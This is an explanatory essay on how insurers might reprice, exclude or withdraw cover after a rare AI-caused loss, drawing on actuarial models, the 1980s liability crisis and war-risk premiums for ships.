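# How a rare AI failure could spread through insurance and financial markets

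## What insurance does, and why other businesses depend on it

An insurance policy is a contract in which a customer pays a fixed price, the premium, and an insurer agrees to pay for certain losses if they happen. Businesses buy policies to recover money after an accident, and because banks, landlords, ports and large customers often refuse to deal with uninsured firms. This demand for proof of insurance is one way an AI failure with limited direct damage could cause much larger losses elsewhere. After a widely reported loss caused by an AI system, insurers might raise their prices, exclude AI from their policies or stop selling cover. A firm whose own AI works perfectly could then breach a loan agreement or lose a customer because it lacks the required insurance.

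Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that, in the worst case, a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage would take several trillion dollars off American GDP over five years. The estimate relies on cyber catastrophe scenarios, and three of the authors, including the lead author, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial stake in AI insurance. As a precedent, the paper cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, which by its figures cost the United States about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $56 billion in lost lives and property. It attributes most of the losses to consumer fear, and says the withdrawal of terrorism insurers made matters worse until the federal government stepped in. Total losses were therefore less than three times direct losses, in a case where the government intervened, whereas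 the paper's worst case implies a ratio of thirty or more.

### How an insurer works

Insurers can promise to pay for accidents because random losses across many customers add up to a fairly steady total. Nobody can predict whether a particular driver will crash this year, but the Chicago Fed's *How Do Property and Casualty Insurers Manage Risk?* (2015) points out that an insurer with 100,000 drivers can predict its total claims within a narrow range.

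Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year, and one firm's loss doesn't make another's more or less likely. On average, 100 firms suffer the loss, so the insurer needs $100 million a year, or $10,000 from each firm, before its own expenses and profit. The number of claims falls between 90 and 110 in about two years out of three, and exceeds 126 in roughly one year in 200. To survive all but the worst year in 200, the insurer therefore needs about $26 million of its own money, called capital, on top of the premiums. Solvency II, the set of rules that Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2024) describes, uses the same standard, requiring insurers to hold enough capital to withstand all but the extreme losses that occur less than once every 200 years.

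The cost of cover changes if all 10,000 firms use one product that has a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere at once. Each firm's odds are the same as before, and the average loss is still $100 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $10 billion. Because this loss is more likely than a one-in-200-year event, the capital has to cover all of it. If investors want 8% a year for putting up the money, the cost of capital alone comes to nearly $80,000 per firm, compared with about $200 when the losses were unrelated. Few firms would pay about $90,000 a year for protection against a 1% chance of losing $1 million, so the insurer will probably sell far less of this cover, or none.

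Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the danger that one cause produces claims on many policies at once. It is their main technical worry about foundation models, the general AI models on which many companies build their own products. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price an AI provider's failure that affects many customers at once.

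Insurers limit their exposure in several ways. Each policy has a limit, the most the insurer will pay, and usually a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the customer bears. Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. In the Chicago Fed's example, a company that insures Californian homes against fire expects $1.5 million of claims in a normal year but could face more than $10 million after a bad season. It keeps the first $10 million of losses, and five reinsurers each cover a successive $20 million layer above that, up to $110 million. Insurers rely more on reinsurance when losses are rarer and larger. In 2013, American insurers passed on 4.3% of their motor premiums to reinsurers, compared with 39.5% of their aircraft premiums. The ten largest reinsurers took about 55% of the world's reinsurance premiums that year, so if a few of them decide to cover less of a risk,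 capacity, the total amount of that risk that insurers and reinsurers are willing to carry, can shrink in many countries at once.

Most business policies last a year. At renewal, the insurer may change the terms or decline to renew, so a change of opinion among insurers reaches their customers gradually, as policies expire. War-risk cover for ships is an exception, because insurers can end it at short notice.

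### What insurers can do after a shock

An alarmed insurer can raise the price, narrow the wording or stop selling. Insurers did all three during the American liability crisis of 1985 and 1986. *Liability Insurance* (1988), based on a survey of buyers by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found median premium increases for large organisations of between 43% and 214% in 1986, depending on the type of policy. The cost of liability insurance rose from 0.3% to 0.6% of those organisations' receipts. A customer who pays more still has cover and can prove it to a bank. GAO thought it unlikely that the increases threatened the survival of the large organisations, but warned that its sample could have missed particular groups in worse trouble.

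An insurer may narrow a policy by lowering the limit, raising the deductible or adding an exclusion, which removes a named kind of loss from cover. The harm comes later, because the customer still holds a policy and a business partner who asks only for a certificate may notice nothing. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, warns that insurers can also cut back AI cover by revising definitions, and that a customer may discover the change only on making a claim. The loss then falls on a firm that had not prepared for it.

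When insurers stop selling a type of cover, customers have no proof of insurance to show those who require it. This happened with insurance against environmental damage in 1985 and 1986, when nearly three-quarters of the large organisations in GAO's survey needed basic cover and could not buy it. In other types of insurance, the main problem was price and shortages were uncommon, although more than 23% of respondents to one questionnaire said an insurer had cancelled or declined to renew their directors' and officers' policy. AI insurance could follow either pattern, but the environmental market may be the closer guide because insurers have little loss history for AI and fear very large claims.

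### The policies that an AI failure would touch

A typical firm holds a bundle of policies, each for a different sort of claim.

General liability insurance covers injury to other people, damage to their property and certain other wrongs, such as libel. Google faces a lawsuit alleging that an AI search feature made up claims about Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, and cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. A smaller business sued over a similar tool on its website would turn to its general liability insurer.

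Professional liability insurance, or "errors and omissions" cover, covers clients' claims over faulty work. American courts have sanctioned dozens of lawyers for filing citations that AI had fabricated, according to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026). A client who lost a case because of such a filing could sue the lawyer for negligence.

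Cyber insurance pays for data breaches and network failures. The trade publication Dataversity gives the example of an AI system that exposes personal data because of a security flaw.

Directors' liability insurance covers claims that a company's leaders mismanaged it or misled investors. *Are You Covered for the Risk?* (2026), by the law firm Buchalter, gives the example of shareholders suing a company over "AI washing", which means boasting of AI capabilities it has not developed.

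If an AI program physically injures somebody, it is unclear whether the general liability insurer or the cyber insurer should pay, lawyer Thomas Bentz says in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. Fenwick adds that the outcome often depends on how the person suing words the claim, so a firm can hold all of these policies and still have a gap in coverage.

Insurers wrote most of this wording before generative AI came into wide use, and it does not mention AI. The result is silent cover, where the policy neither names the risk nor excludes it, and the insurer usually charged nothing for it. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight) was silent. Affirmative cover, which expressly covers a named risk at a price set for that risk, exists for AI with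 limits of up to $50 million. Silent cover suits customers well enough until a big loss, when the insurer learns that it has been carrying the risk for free and cannot tell how much of it is on its books. The quickest remedy is to exclude the risk, and many insurers have already sought regulators' approval to do so.

### Why other businesses ask for proof

A company that hires a supplier, or lends to it, wants to know that somebody with money will pay if the supplier causes harm. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it "utterly routine" for business customers to refuse suppliers who cannot prove they have the relevant cover. Commercial landlords commonly require insurance of their tenants, banks write it into loan agreements, and aircraft owners will not lease planes to an airline without it. When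 terrorism cover vanished after the 2001 attacks, Trout and colleagues write, borrowers could not meet their loan conditions and major construction projects stopped.

Nearly all major oil terminals admit only tankers with liability insurance, which shipowners generally buy from a liability club, a mutual insurer that they own together. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off this insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude. Shipowners would not load oil that they could not unload, and Iran's oil exports plummeted. An oil embargo and banking sanctions were also in force, so the loss of insurance may not explain the whole fall, but it deterred shipowners without anyone having to stop a ship at sea.

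CSIS concludes that for many businesses, perhaps most, lack of insurance for an activity amounts to a ban on it. The richest companies are an exception. OpenAI can reportedly buy only about $300 million of cover, far less than the claims it could face, but it continues to operate. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that the company is reportedly using some of its own funds to pay it. A company with billions from investors can act as its own insurer, but a forty-person software firm cannot when its biggest customer requires an insurance certificate. An AI failure would spread to the wider economy mostly through firms like that one.

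### The chain from incident to share prices

In order, the links are these:

1. An AI-caused incident occurs, that is, an event in which the failure or action of an AI system is a material cause of loss.
2. Insurers, investors and the public change their beliefs about how likely the next one is and how bad it could be. Much depends on the incident's salience, meaning how strongly it holds their attention, whatever it cost.
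3. Insurers' capital comes under pressure, either from the claims themselves or because insurers and reinsurers now set more money aside against the AI risk they already carry.
4. Insurers write exclusions, raise premiums or withdraw.
5. Firms that use AI can no longer show the cover that customers and lenders demand, and contracts stall.
6. Lenders charge those firms more or turn them away, and share prices fall, including those of companies that had no incident.

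Insurers can pull back without losing capital. Commercial insurance prices around the world rose 18% in the first quarter of 2021, and the Society of Actuaries' *Understanding the Current Underwriting Cycle* attributes the tight market mostly to insurers' reduced appetite for risk "rather than a shortage of capital per se". Insurers and reinsurers had raised nearly $15 billion of new equity the year before. British insurers now hold about 190% of their required capital, according to Insurance Times. A change in insurers' beliefs could therefore be enough to start a retreat from AI, well before any insurer was short of money. The chain of effects can also stop early. If insurers only raise prices, most customers will pay, and high prices may attract new insurers. A customer who badly needs a supplier may waive the contract's insurance requirement.

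Insurers might also prevent the incident. They pay for accidents, so they gain from having fewer of them. In 1894, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment that was starting fires. In practice, a product came to need the laboratory's mark to be insured, and lawmakers later wrote such standards into building codes. Many advocates of AI insurance hope insurers will act as private safety regulators for AI in the same way. A long-standing objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats insurers' success in limiting moral hazard as varying with the type of customer, risk and insurer, and with the structure of the market.

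A competing view is that insurers spread the harm, turning one company's disaster into a shortage of insurance for everyone. CSIS thinks that American insurers are already "regulating by withdrawal", mainly because they cannot see which AI models their customers run, what the models are used for, or whether the safeguards customers describe exist. Insurers that can check a safeguard can make it a condition of cover. Without such checks, they cannot tell careful customers from careless ones, and after a frightening incident they are likely to treat both as careless.

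## How a single event changes the price of a rare risk

After a loss, insurers sometimes raise prices by far more in total than the loss cost them. One reason is that the event may convince them such losses happen more often than they had thought. Another is ambiguity, since insurers tend to charge extra when they cannot say how likely a loss is. The third is a shortage of capital, if claims have used up money that insurers need to support other policies. Each would raise prices for different customers and for a different length of time, so the pattern of price rises after an AI-caused incident would give some clue to why prices rose.

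### Learning from one event

One more house fire barely changes an insurer's estimate of fire risk, because the insurer already pays for thousands of fires a year. If a risk has hardly ever produced a claim, the insurer starts from a guess, and a single event can change that guess a great deal.

Actuaries, the specialists who work out insurance prices, have a standard way of combining a starting guess with later experience. It amounts to Bayes's theorem, as Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, explain, and an actuary with little past data starts from a wider range of possible answers. In one common version, the Gamma-Poisson model, events arrive at random with an average yearly frequency that the insurer does not know. The insurer sums up its beliefs, called its prior, in two numbers, a shape *a* and a rate *b*, which work like an imaginary record of *a* events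 in *b* years. Its best estimate of the frequency is *a*/*b*. If it then sees *k* events in *t* years, the estimate becomes:

(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *t*)

Suppose two insurers each expect one event in 100 years. One has a weak prior, with a shape of 0.2 and a rate of 20, as if it had watched for 20 years and seen a fifth of an event. The other has a strong prior, with a shape of 2 and a rate of 200. An event then happens the next year.

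| | Weak prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the event | 0.2 / 20 = 1% | 2 / 200 = 1% |
| Estimate after the event | 1.2 / 21 = 5.7% | 3 / 201 = 1.5% |

Neither insurer has made a mistake. They charged the same price the year before and saw the same event, but one now thinks the risk is nearly six times as large and the other thinks it is 1.5 times as large. The higher estimate also falls slowly. The insurer with the weak prior estimates the risk as 1.2 divided by the total number of years, so its estimate returns to 2% when the total reaches 60, after 39 years without another event. It returns to 1% after 99 such years.

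An event can raise prices by more than it cost insurers, because a small loss can increase their estimate of the chance of a large one. Suppose a near miss costs insurers $1 million, but they still expect a failure of that kind to cost $100 million. With the weak prior, their expected cost rises from $1 million to $5.7 million a year. They would need an extra $4.7 million in premiums in the first year alone, nearly five times what they paid out.

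Competition can limit the price increase. If the insurer with the strong prior sells at a price that reflects 1.5%, customers will leave the insurer with the weak prior. But this requires that some insurer has a strong prior and that customers believe it will survive to pay claims. A highly salient event might also lead insurers to raise their prices more than the arithmetic justifies, and to outsiders, an insurer that overreacts looks much like one with a weak prior.

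Insurers who learn rationally from an event should at least be selective about which estimates they change. *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance* (Froot and O'Connell, 1999) gives the example of a winter freeze in New England, which might change insurers' estimates of freezes, or of the cost of repairing houses in New England, but gives them little information about earthquakes in California.

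### Charging for not knowing

Suppose an event leaves the average expert estimate of a risk unchanged, but the experts start to disagree. In surveys, insurers say they would charge more, although an insurer that cared only about its average profit would charge the same as before.

Hogarth and Kunreuther surveyed the 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society living in North America, and 42% sent back usable answers. In the main study, 469 actuaries advised an imaginary computer maker on the price of a one-year warranty against the failure of a part that cost $100 to repair. Some read that experts agreed on the probability of a failure, while others read that experts disagreed sharply but were told to treat the same number as their own best estimate. Hogarth and Kunreuther also varied the probability (0.1%, 1% or 10%), the number of computers, and whether failures were unrelated or came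 from one manufacturing flaw that would break every machine.

When failures were unrelated and the experts agreed on their probability, expected claims averaged 85% of the price the actuaries set. When the experts disagreed, the actuaries added a much larger margin, and expected claims averaged 56% of the price. For a single flaw that would break every computer at once, the averages were 60% when the experts agreed and 36% when they disagreed. Six actuaries refused to insure at all. The experts disagreed in all six cases, and five of those cases also involved the single flaw.

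The single-flaw case is the most informative because ordinary caution about large losses cannot explain the price gap. Either every computer breaks or none does, so an insurer whose best estimate is 1% faces a 1% chance of paying for all of them, whether or not the experts agree. The standard theory of rational choice therefore predicts no surcharge for disagreement. But with 100,000 computers and a 1% probability, the typical price per computer was about $1.20 when the experts agreed and about $11 when they disagreed, against expected claims of $1. Only about 20 actuaries answered each version, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

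Some actuaries wrote their calculations on the form. One priced a 35% chance of losing $100,000 at its expected loss of $35,000 when the experts agreed. When they disagreed, the same actuary multiplied that price by 1.25, labelled the multiplier "Conf factor" and charged $43,750.

Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, asked the same sort of question of underwriters, who decide whether to sell a policy and at what price. For one scenario, a leaking underground tank with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim, expected claims were $10,000. The underwriters' average price was equivalent to:

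- $17,500 if both the probability and the size of the loss were clear
- $24,400 if only the size was uncertain
- $27,000 if only the probability was uncertain
- $32,300 if both were uncertain

An actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer may each add a margin to the same policy without knowing that the others have. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that insurers ask actuaries to state their adjustments openly.

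In interviews, reinsurers said they would probably still cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, but might charge more. They tended to refuse at any price if they felt "there is something you don't know that could make a difference". This distinction may matter a good deal for AI. Only 9% of the reinsurers and 19% of the underwriters who received the questionnaire answered it, so the respondents may not be typical.

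A later experiment by Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), reported in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, found a smaller effect. They asked 80 people at American insurers to price flood, hurricane and fire cover for a house that would suffer a $100,000 loss. In one version, two risk-modelling firms both put the yearly chance at 1%. In another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and in a third, one firm said 0.5% and the other 2%. Average one-year premiums were 25% higher with the range, and 30% higher with the conflicting figures, than with the agreed 1%. However, the midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer that averaged the two would charge 25% more even if ambiguity didn't bother it. The researchers checked for this and still found a surcharge, but they used $1,125 as the expected loss at that midpoint, when it should be $1,250. Median premiums rose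 by at least 50%, so averaging probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

*Ambiguity and Insurance* (Dietz and Walker, 2017) gives a reason why a sensible insurer would charge more for an ambiguous risk. An insurer that wants to keep its chance of ruin low has to allow for the more pessimistic estimates. Under fairly general conditions, a more ambiguous set of policies therefore needs at least as much capital as a less ambiguous one, and the higher price pays for any extra capital.

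All these surveys used hypothetical policies, and nobody lost money by quoting too high. They show that insurers dislike disputed odds. It is reasonable to infer that an event that starts a dispute about the odds will raise prices, but none of the surveys tested this by following the same insurers before and after a real event.

### Running short of capital

An insurer's capital limits how many policies it can credibly sell. If a hurricane wipes out part of that capital, the insurer has to replace it or sell less. The economists Ralph Winter and Anne Gron built the capacity-constraint theory on the idea that insurers cannot replace lost capital within days, as they could if capital markets were perfect. Managers know more about their company's finances than investors do, so investors tend to treat a sale of new shares as bad news and pay less for them. Many insurers therefore sell less cover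 at higher prices until profits rebuild their capital.

Both this theory and learning predict dearer cover after a disaster. To separate them, Froot and O'Connell looked at who paid the increase. They studied 489 contracts from 1970 to 1994, through which 37 American insurers bought reinsurance against natural catastrophes. For each contract they estimated the expected loss by simulating 1,250 years of earthquakes, fires and storms, and they defined the price as the premium divided by that expected loss. They then fitted an equation that in simplified form is:

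change in price = β × (catastrophe losses) + γ × (catastrophe losses × the contract's exposure to that sort of catastrophe)

If insurers are only learning, γ should be positive and β should be about zero, because a hurricane would raise the price of hurricane cover but not the price of other cover. If they are short of capital, β should be positive, because one pool of money supports every contract.

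β was much the larger. A $10 billion catastrophe raised prices in the following year by between 19% and a little over 40%, depending on how Froot and O'Connell measured exposure, and cut the amount of reinsurance that insurers bought by between 5% and 16%. On the measure that gave 19%, an insurer with the whole market in the stricken region paid only about 4 percentage points more than one with no business there. Prices also rose sharply after Hurricane Andrew, which cost insurers about $20 billion in 1992, for insurers with no customers in the Southeast. The contracts least exposed to hurricanes rose most.

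Froot and O'Connell also considered whether reinsurers' market power explained the high prices in *On The Pricing of Intermediated Risks*. They concluded that it could not fully explain them, and that the cost of capital played an important part.

A disaster could make insurers more pessimistic about catastrophes in general, which would raise every price, and the test can't distinguish this from the effect of lost capital. The study is good evidence that very large claims raise the price of unrelated cover. But because Hurricane Andrew was so large, it provides hardly any evidence about the effect of a small claim that frightens people.

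### The liability crisis of the mid-1980s

No single catastrophe like Hurricane Andrew set off the American liability crisis. Cummins and Weiss report in *The Structure, Conduct, and Regulation of the Property-Liability Insurance Industry* that liability premiums across the industry rose 78% in 1985 and a further 68% in 1986, nearly tripling in two years. Cover also shrank. *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis* records that insurers cut the cover of Hartford, Connecticut, from $31 million to $4 million. The Canadian city of Mississauga paid twice the premium for less than half its previous cover, so the price of each dollar of cover more than quadrupled.

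The usual explanation is that, over about 20 years, American courts had widened the rules on who was liable and for what, and injured people brought more claims and won larger ones. Insurers could not easily charge for this in advance because they commonly sold "occurrence" policies, which cover harm done during the policy year however late the lawsuit arrives. A 1984 ruling that widened liability could raise the cost of a policy sold in 1970. Legal changes could therefore work in all three ways at once. Insurers learned that claims were more common, found the next ruling hard to predict, and had to set aside money for policies they could no longer reprice. Many tried to switch to "claims-made" policies, which cover only claims that arrive during the year.

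Many people disagreed with this account. *The Performance of Liability Insurance in States with Different Products-Liability Statutes* lists falling interest rates and collusion among insurers as rival explanations. Insurers invest liability premiums for years before they pay the claims, so they need higher premiums when their investments earn less. In 1988, 19 state attorneys general sued the industry, alleging that insurers had conspired to push customers on to claims-made policies. Others blamed thinly capitalised reinsurers, which had sold cover too cheaply in the years before. Consumer Watchdog's *Insurance Crisis* blames insurers that behave like any other profit-seeking financial firm.

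Each of these explanations is incomplete. Slow legal change can explain which kinds of cover were affected, but not why prices jumped in 1985 instead of rising gradually from 1970. Falling interest rates would raise the price of all cover whose claims are paid years later, yet pollution insurance almost disappeared while most other types only became more expensive. Price fixing would have been hard among the 617 companies that sold general liability insurance in 1985, up from 573 in 1981, although insurers did share loss data and do much of their rate-setting jointly.

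Winter (1991), in *The Liability Insurance Market*, argues that uncertainty, together with the gap between what insurers and investors know, can fully explain these cycles. But as *Availability Crises in Insurance Markets* points out, lost capital does not by itself explain why insurers would refuse to sell at any price. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that insurers short of capital cut back first on the risks they find hardest to estimate, where ambiguity already made them uneasy. That seems to me the most convincing explanation of why pollution cover disappeared.

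Recovery depended on the type of cover. An earlier crisis in medical malpractice insurance eased after states changed their liability laws and doctors set up their own mutual insurers. The market for pollution cover had not recovered when Cummins and Weiss wrote, several years after the crisis. The market for AI cover could follow a similar course without any disaster. For example, a court decision that made businesses liable for most of what their AI systems tell customers would raise the cost of the silent cover that insurers had already sold.

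### What an AI incident would do

Suppose a retailer's AI agent pays fraudulent refunds for a month before anyone notices, and insurers lose $100 million. The lost capital would have little effect on prices. If Froot and O'Connell's estimates hold for smaller losses, it would raise catastrophe reinsurance prices by 0.2% to 0.4%, and probably by less today because the market is larger.

Learning would matter much more for AI, because insurers' beliefs about it resemble the weak prior. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, and argue that pricing models built on past claims will always lag behind. Twenty years of experience with older software is poor evidence about this year's agents. Years without an incident also count for less if the product keeps changing, so the estimate might take longer than 39 years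 to come down. But the incident also becomes weaker evidence as the product changes, and insurers have a good reason to disregard it if the developer finds and fixes the fault.

Ambiguity about the odds would probably determine whether cover became more expensive or hard to get. The actuaries in Hogarth and Kunreuther's survey demanded the largest margins when the odds were disputed and one flaw could affect everyone insured. An AI model that many companies share fits that description fairly well. Insurers also know little about the AI their customers use, and reinsurers said that a lack of that kind of information led them to refuse cover.

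The pattern of price changes would help show which cause was at work. If insurers were mainly learning about the risk, retailers with similar refund agents would pay much more, while a law firm that uses AI for research would pay about the same. Insurers with the most data of their own would raise their prices least. If ambiguity were the main cause, prices would rise for AI users of every kind, quotes for the same customer would vary widely, and some insurers would decline to quote. Prices could then fall quickly once good testing settled the dispute over the risk, without decades free of failures. If capital were short, prices would also rise for policies unrelated to AI, such as fire cover for warehouses, and the insurers that had paid the most in claims would raise their prices the most.

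Silent cover, where policies neither name nor exclude AI failures, could make it harder to tell why prices rose after an event. If insurers raised their estimate of the failure rate on policies they had already sold from 1% to 5.7%, they would need more capital at once, even though they had paid few claims. They might then raise prices for unrelated insurance after a small loss, which would look as if claims had depleted the industry's capital.

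Premiums alone could also mislead. An insurer that adds an AI exclusion but leaves the premium unchanged has raised the price of the remaining cover, yet anyone tracking premiums would see no reaction. Froot and O'Connell avoided this problem by dividing each premium by the contract's expected loss. Few people outside an insurance company could do this for AI, because the calculation depends on policy wording that insurers rarely publish and on loss estimates that insurers themselves do not yet trust.

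## How war-risk insurance for ships responds to attacks

Insurers who cover ships against war can raise their prices within days of an attack, and brokers often tell the trade press what insurers are quoting. Shipping is therefore a good market for studying how a frightening event changes the price of a rare risk. As with AI, past claims are a poor guide to the next loss. *Are you ready for war* (2019), a guide for shipowners by the broker Gallagher, reports that London underwriters believe it is nearly impossible to build a model that prices war risk. Most published rates are quotes from a few brokers and underwriters, many of them anonymous, and owners may pay less, so small differences between quotes mean little.

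### Which policy pays for what

Several policies cover a single voyage. The owner's hull and machinery policy pays for ordinary damage to the ship, such as collision damage. Hull war cover pays if a missile or mine damages the ship or a government seizes it. Cargo owners insure their goods separately and buy war cover as an extra. Liability clubs pay for harm to third parties, including pollution and injuries to crew.

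The clubs tend to insure big oil tankers' liabilities through mutual cover, in which members share large losses by paying more later. Smaller ships, and the charterers who hire ships, often have fixed-premium cover instead. A club cannot ask these customers for more money after a bad year, as Insurance Journal's *Ship Insurers’ Exodus From Russia-Ukraine Risks Gathers Momentum* (2022) explains, so it relies more on reinsurers.

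Owners can also insure against a ship getting stuck. In Argus' *Q&A* (2026), the insurance broker George Grishin describes a common London extension to war cover. If war prevents a ship from leaving port for an agreed period, typically six or 12 months, the insurer can treat the ship as a total loss even if it is undamaged. Some owners with ships stuck in Ukrainian ports in 2022 and 2023 eventually recovered the full value.

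### From a nearly free policy to a weekly charge

In peacetime, war cover costs very little. In an example from Gallagher, the owner of a $65 million tanker pays $130,000 a year for ordinary hull cover and $9,750 for worldwide war cover. The equivalent war premium for an average family car would be under £1 a year, according to the Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London. Insurers can charge so little because they can change the terms when danger appears, so they do not have to collect money in advance for a war that may never happen.

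The response to attacks usually starts with the Joint War Committee, a group of London underwriters that publishes a list of dangerous waters. A ship's yearly war-risk policy covers waters that are not on the list. Under the wording in Swedish Club's *Listed Areas as per 13 March 2026* (2026), an owner who wants to enter a listed area must first notify the insurers and agree any new terms and additional premium. If the owner sails in without doing so, the insurers can refuse to pay for a loss.

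Insurers can add an excluded area to an existing policy by sending a notice of cancellation. Steamship Mutual's *Notice of Cancellation Administration Clause*, dated March 2022, sets the notice period at seven days, or 72 hours if the circumstances involve China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The period starts one working day after the insurer sends the notice, so a 72-hour notice sent on a Monday would take effect at the end of Friday. If the owner does nothing, the cover restarts automatically with the longer list of excluded areas.

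The owner then needs a new quote for each visit. The additional premium is a percentage of the ship's insured value and typically covers seven days. Rates can change daily, and insurers consider the ship's flag, owner and cargo, so two ships on the same route may get different quotes. An owner who makes no claim may get a discount, which Grishin put at 35% to 50% for ships staying in the Gulf in April 2026.

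Reinsurers can cancel too, and insurers then have to carry the whole risk or cancel the cover they sell. In August 2026, five liability clubs announced they were ending part of their war cover for the Bab al-Mandab strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea. Max Lin of S&P Global reported that their reinsurers had cancelled first, and described the clubs' decision as a technical step while they renegotiated.

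### What an additional premium costs

Suppose an owner has insured a tanker for $100 million and it carries two million barrels of oil.

| Additional premium | Cost for seven days | Cost per barrel | Chance of total loss that would use up the premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $250,000 | 12.5 cents | 1 in 400 |
| 1% | $1 million | 50 cents | 1 in 100 |
| 5% | $5 million | $2.50 | 1 in 20 |

At Gallagher's peacetime rate, the same ship's war cover would cost $15,000 for a whole year. The cost also depends on how long the ship stays in the area. If it needs 20 days to enter, load and leave, the owner must buy three periods of cover, which cost $3 million at a 1% rate.

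Charterers usually pay the additional premium, which is easier to bear when the cargo is valuable. At $80 a barrel, the tanker's oil is worth $160 million, so a premium of 5% of the ship's value adds about 3% to the cost of the oil. For a bulk carrier worth $30 million carrying wheat worth $12 million, the same rate comes to $1.5 million, an eighth of the cargo's value, and the grain trader may buy wheat from another country instead.

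### Gulf tankers in the 1980s

Attacks on merchant ships became a large part of the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988. Iraq attacked 283 vessels and Iran 168. According to Insurance Day, the typical additional premium was about 5%.

In September 1980, London underwriters announced a 300% rise in cargo premiums for ships bound for Iran and Iraq, before either side began singling out merchant ships, according to *Strait of Hormuz*, by the Strauss Center at the University of Texas. After an attack on the Saudi tanker *Yanbu Pride* in May 1984, the hull rate for Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, reached 7.5%.

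That month, The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf's tanker traffic slips as insurance rates go up* reported that Gulf tanker traffic had fallen to an eighth of its usual volume, which brokers and insurers blamed on higher insurance rates. But missiles had hit four ships the week before, so owners and crews had a more direct reason to stay away. In July, *Insurance cut* (1984), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that Lloyd's had lowered the rate for Kharg from 5% to 4% after about two weeks without a confirmed attack. The rate for Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and nearby states went from 0.375% back to 0.25%. Kuwait had cancelled its Lloyd's war cover the previous week because of the higher rate.

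Rates rose and fell with the attacks for the next four years. They halved in January 1985 and doubled again that May. By December 1986, insurers wanted 60% of a ship's value for a six-month charter in the waters around Iran, or about 2.3% a week. Iran offered its own hull cover for 15%, guaranteed by a London bank, and many tanker owners took it, a broker told The Christian Science Monitor in *`We're losing a ship a week' in Gulf war, says tanker broker*. In September 1987, as attackers hit nine ships in a day, underwriters raised premiums across the Gulf by 50%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lloyd’s Imposes 50% Boost in Insurance Premiums*. Underwriters cut cargo rates by up to a third in August 1988, after the United Nations set a date for a ceasefire, the newspaper reported in *Insurers Cut Rates for Cargo in Gulf*.

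Most ships kept sailing. The Strauss Center reports that commercial shipping fell by 25% at first, but that attacks disrupted no more than 2% of the ships passing through the Gulf even in the worst period. Iran lowered its oil price to make up for the premiums. Claims reached about $2 billion by the end of the war, half of them at Lloyd's.

### Yemen after the *Limburg*

On 6 October 2002, al-Qaeda attacked the French tanker *Limburg* off the Yemeni port of Mukalla. Underwriters tripled premiums for ships calling at Yemen, to as much as $300,000 a ship. Within ten days, Yemen's transport ministry complained of "unreasonable steps" by insurers in a notice reprinted in MarineLink's *Yemeni Ports Seek Safety in Shipping* (2002).

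Traffic at Aden's container terminal fell from 40,000 standard containers a month to about 5,000, even though the terminal is several hundred kilometres from Mukalla (Al-Saqqaf, 2004, *Aden Container Terminal reawakens*). According to Gulf News' *Sea Views*, the US State Department said activity at Yemeni ports had fallen by 50% because of war-risk premiums. Fear of another attack probably also reduced traffic, especially as al-Qaeda had bombed an American warship in Aden harbour two years earlier.

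Shipping lines could also avoid Aden cheaply, while oil buyers could not replace Kharg as easily. The container line APL served Aden with small feeder ships from Salalah in Oman and did not send a main-line ship there again until August 2004, according to Yemen Times' *Is APL returning to ACT?* (2004). Traffic at Aden's container terminal recovered to 30,000 containers in January 2004, 15 months after the attack. Al-Saqqaf credits a new operator, which took over in November 2003, so the recovery date is weak evidence of how long the insurance shock lasted.

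### The Black Sea from 2022

The Joint War Committee listed Russian and Ukrainian waters in the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov on 15 February 2022, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Lloyd’s Joint War Committee lists northern half of Black Sea*. Russia invaded nine days later. On the Monday of that week, the additional premium was about 0.025%. By Friday, quotes ranged from 1% to 5%, Insurance Journal (2022) reported, so the price rose at least fortyfold in four days. Ukraine closed its ports to commercial ships, so shipowners could not have used them at any premium.

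Russian ports stayed open, but insurers disagreed widely about the danger. Lloyd's List found rates between 0.25% and 5% of a ship's value, with the market settling around 1%. One underwriter it quoted thought sanctions were deterring shipowners more than the cost of insurance. Koh and Nightingale (2022), in *The cost of insuring merchant ships sailing to the Black Sea*, reported quotes of up to 10% in April. For a $50 million tanker, that was $5 million, about $1.5 million more than the cost of hiring the ship. Some insurers deliberately quoted prices they knew customers would refuse. Insurance Day's *Russia ports war risk cover surges to 'staggering' levels* treated a 10% quote as an outlier and found most cover available at 1% to 5%.

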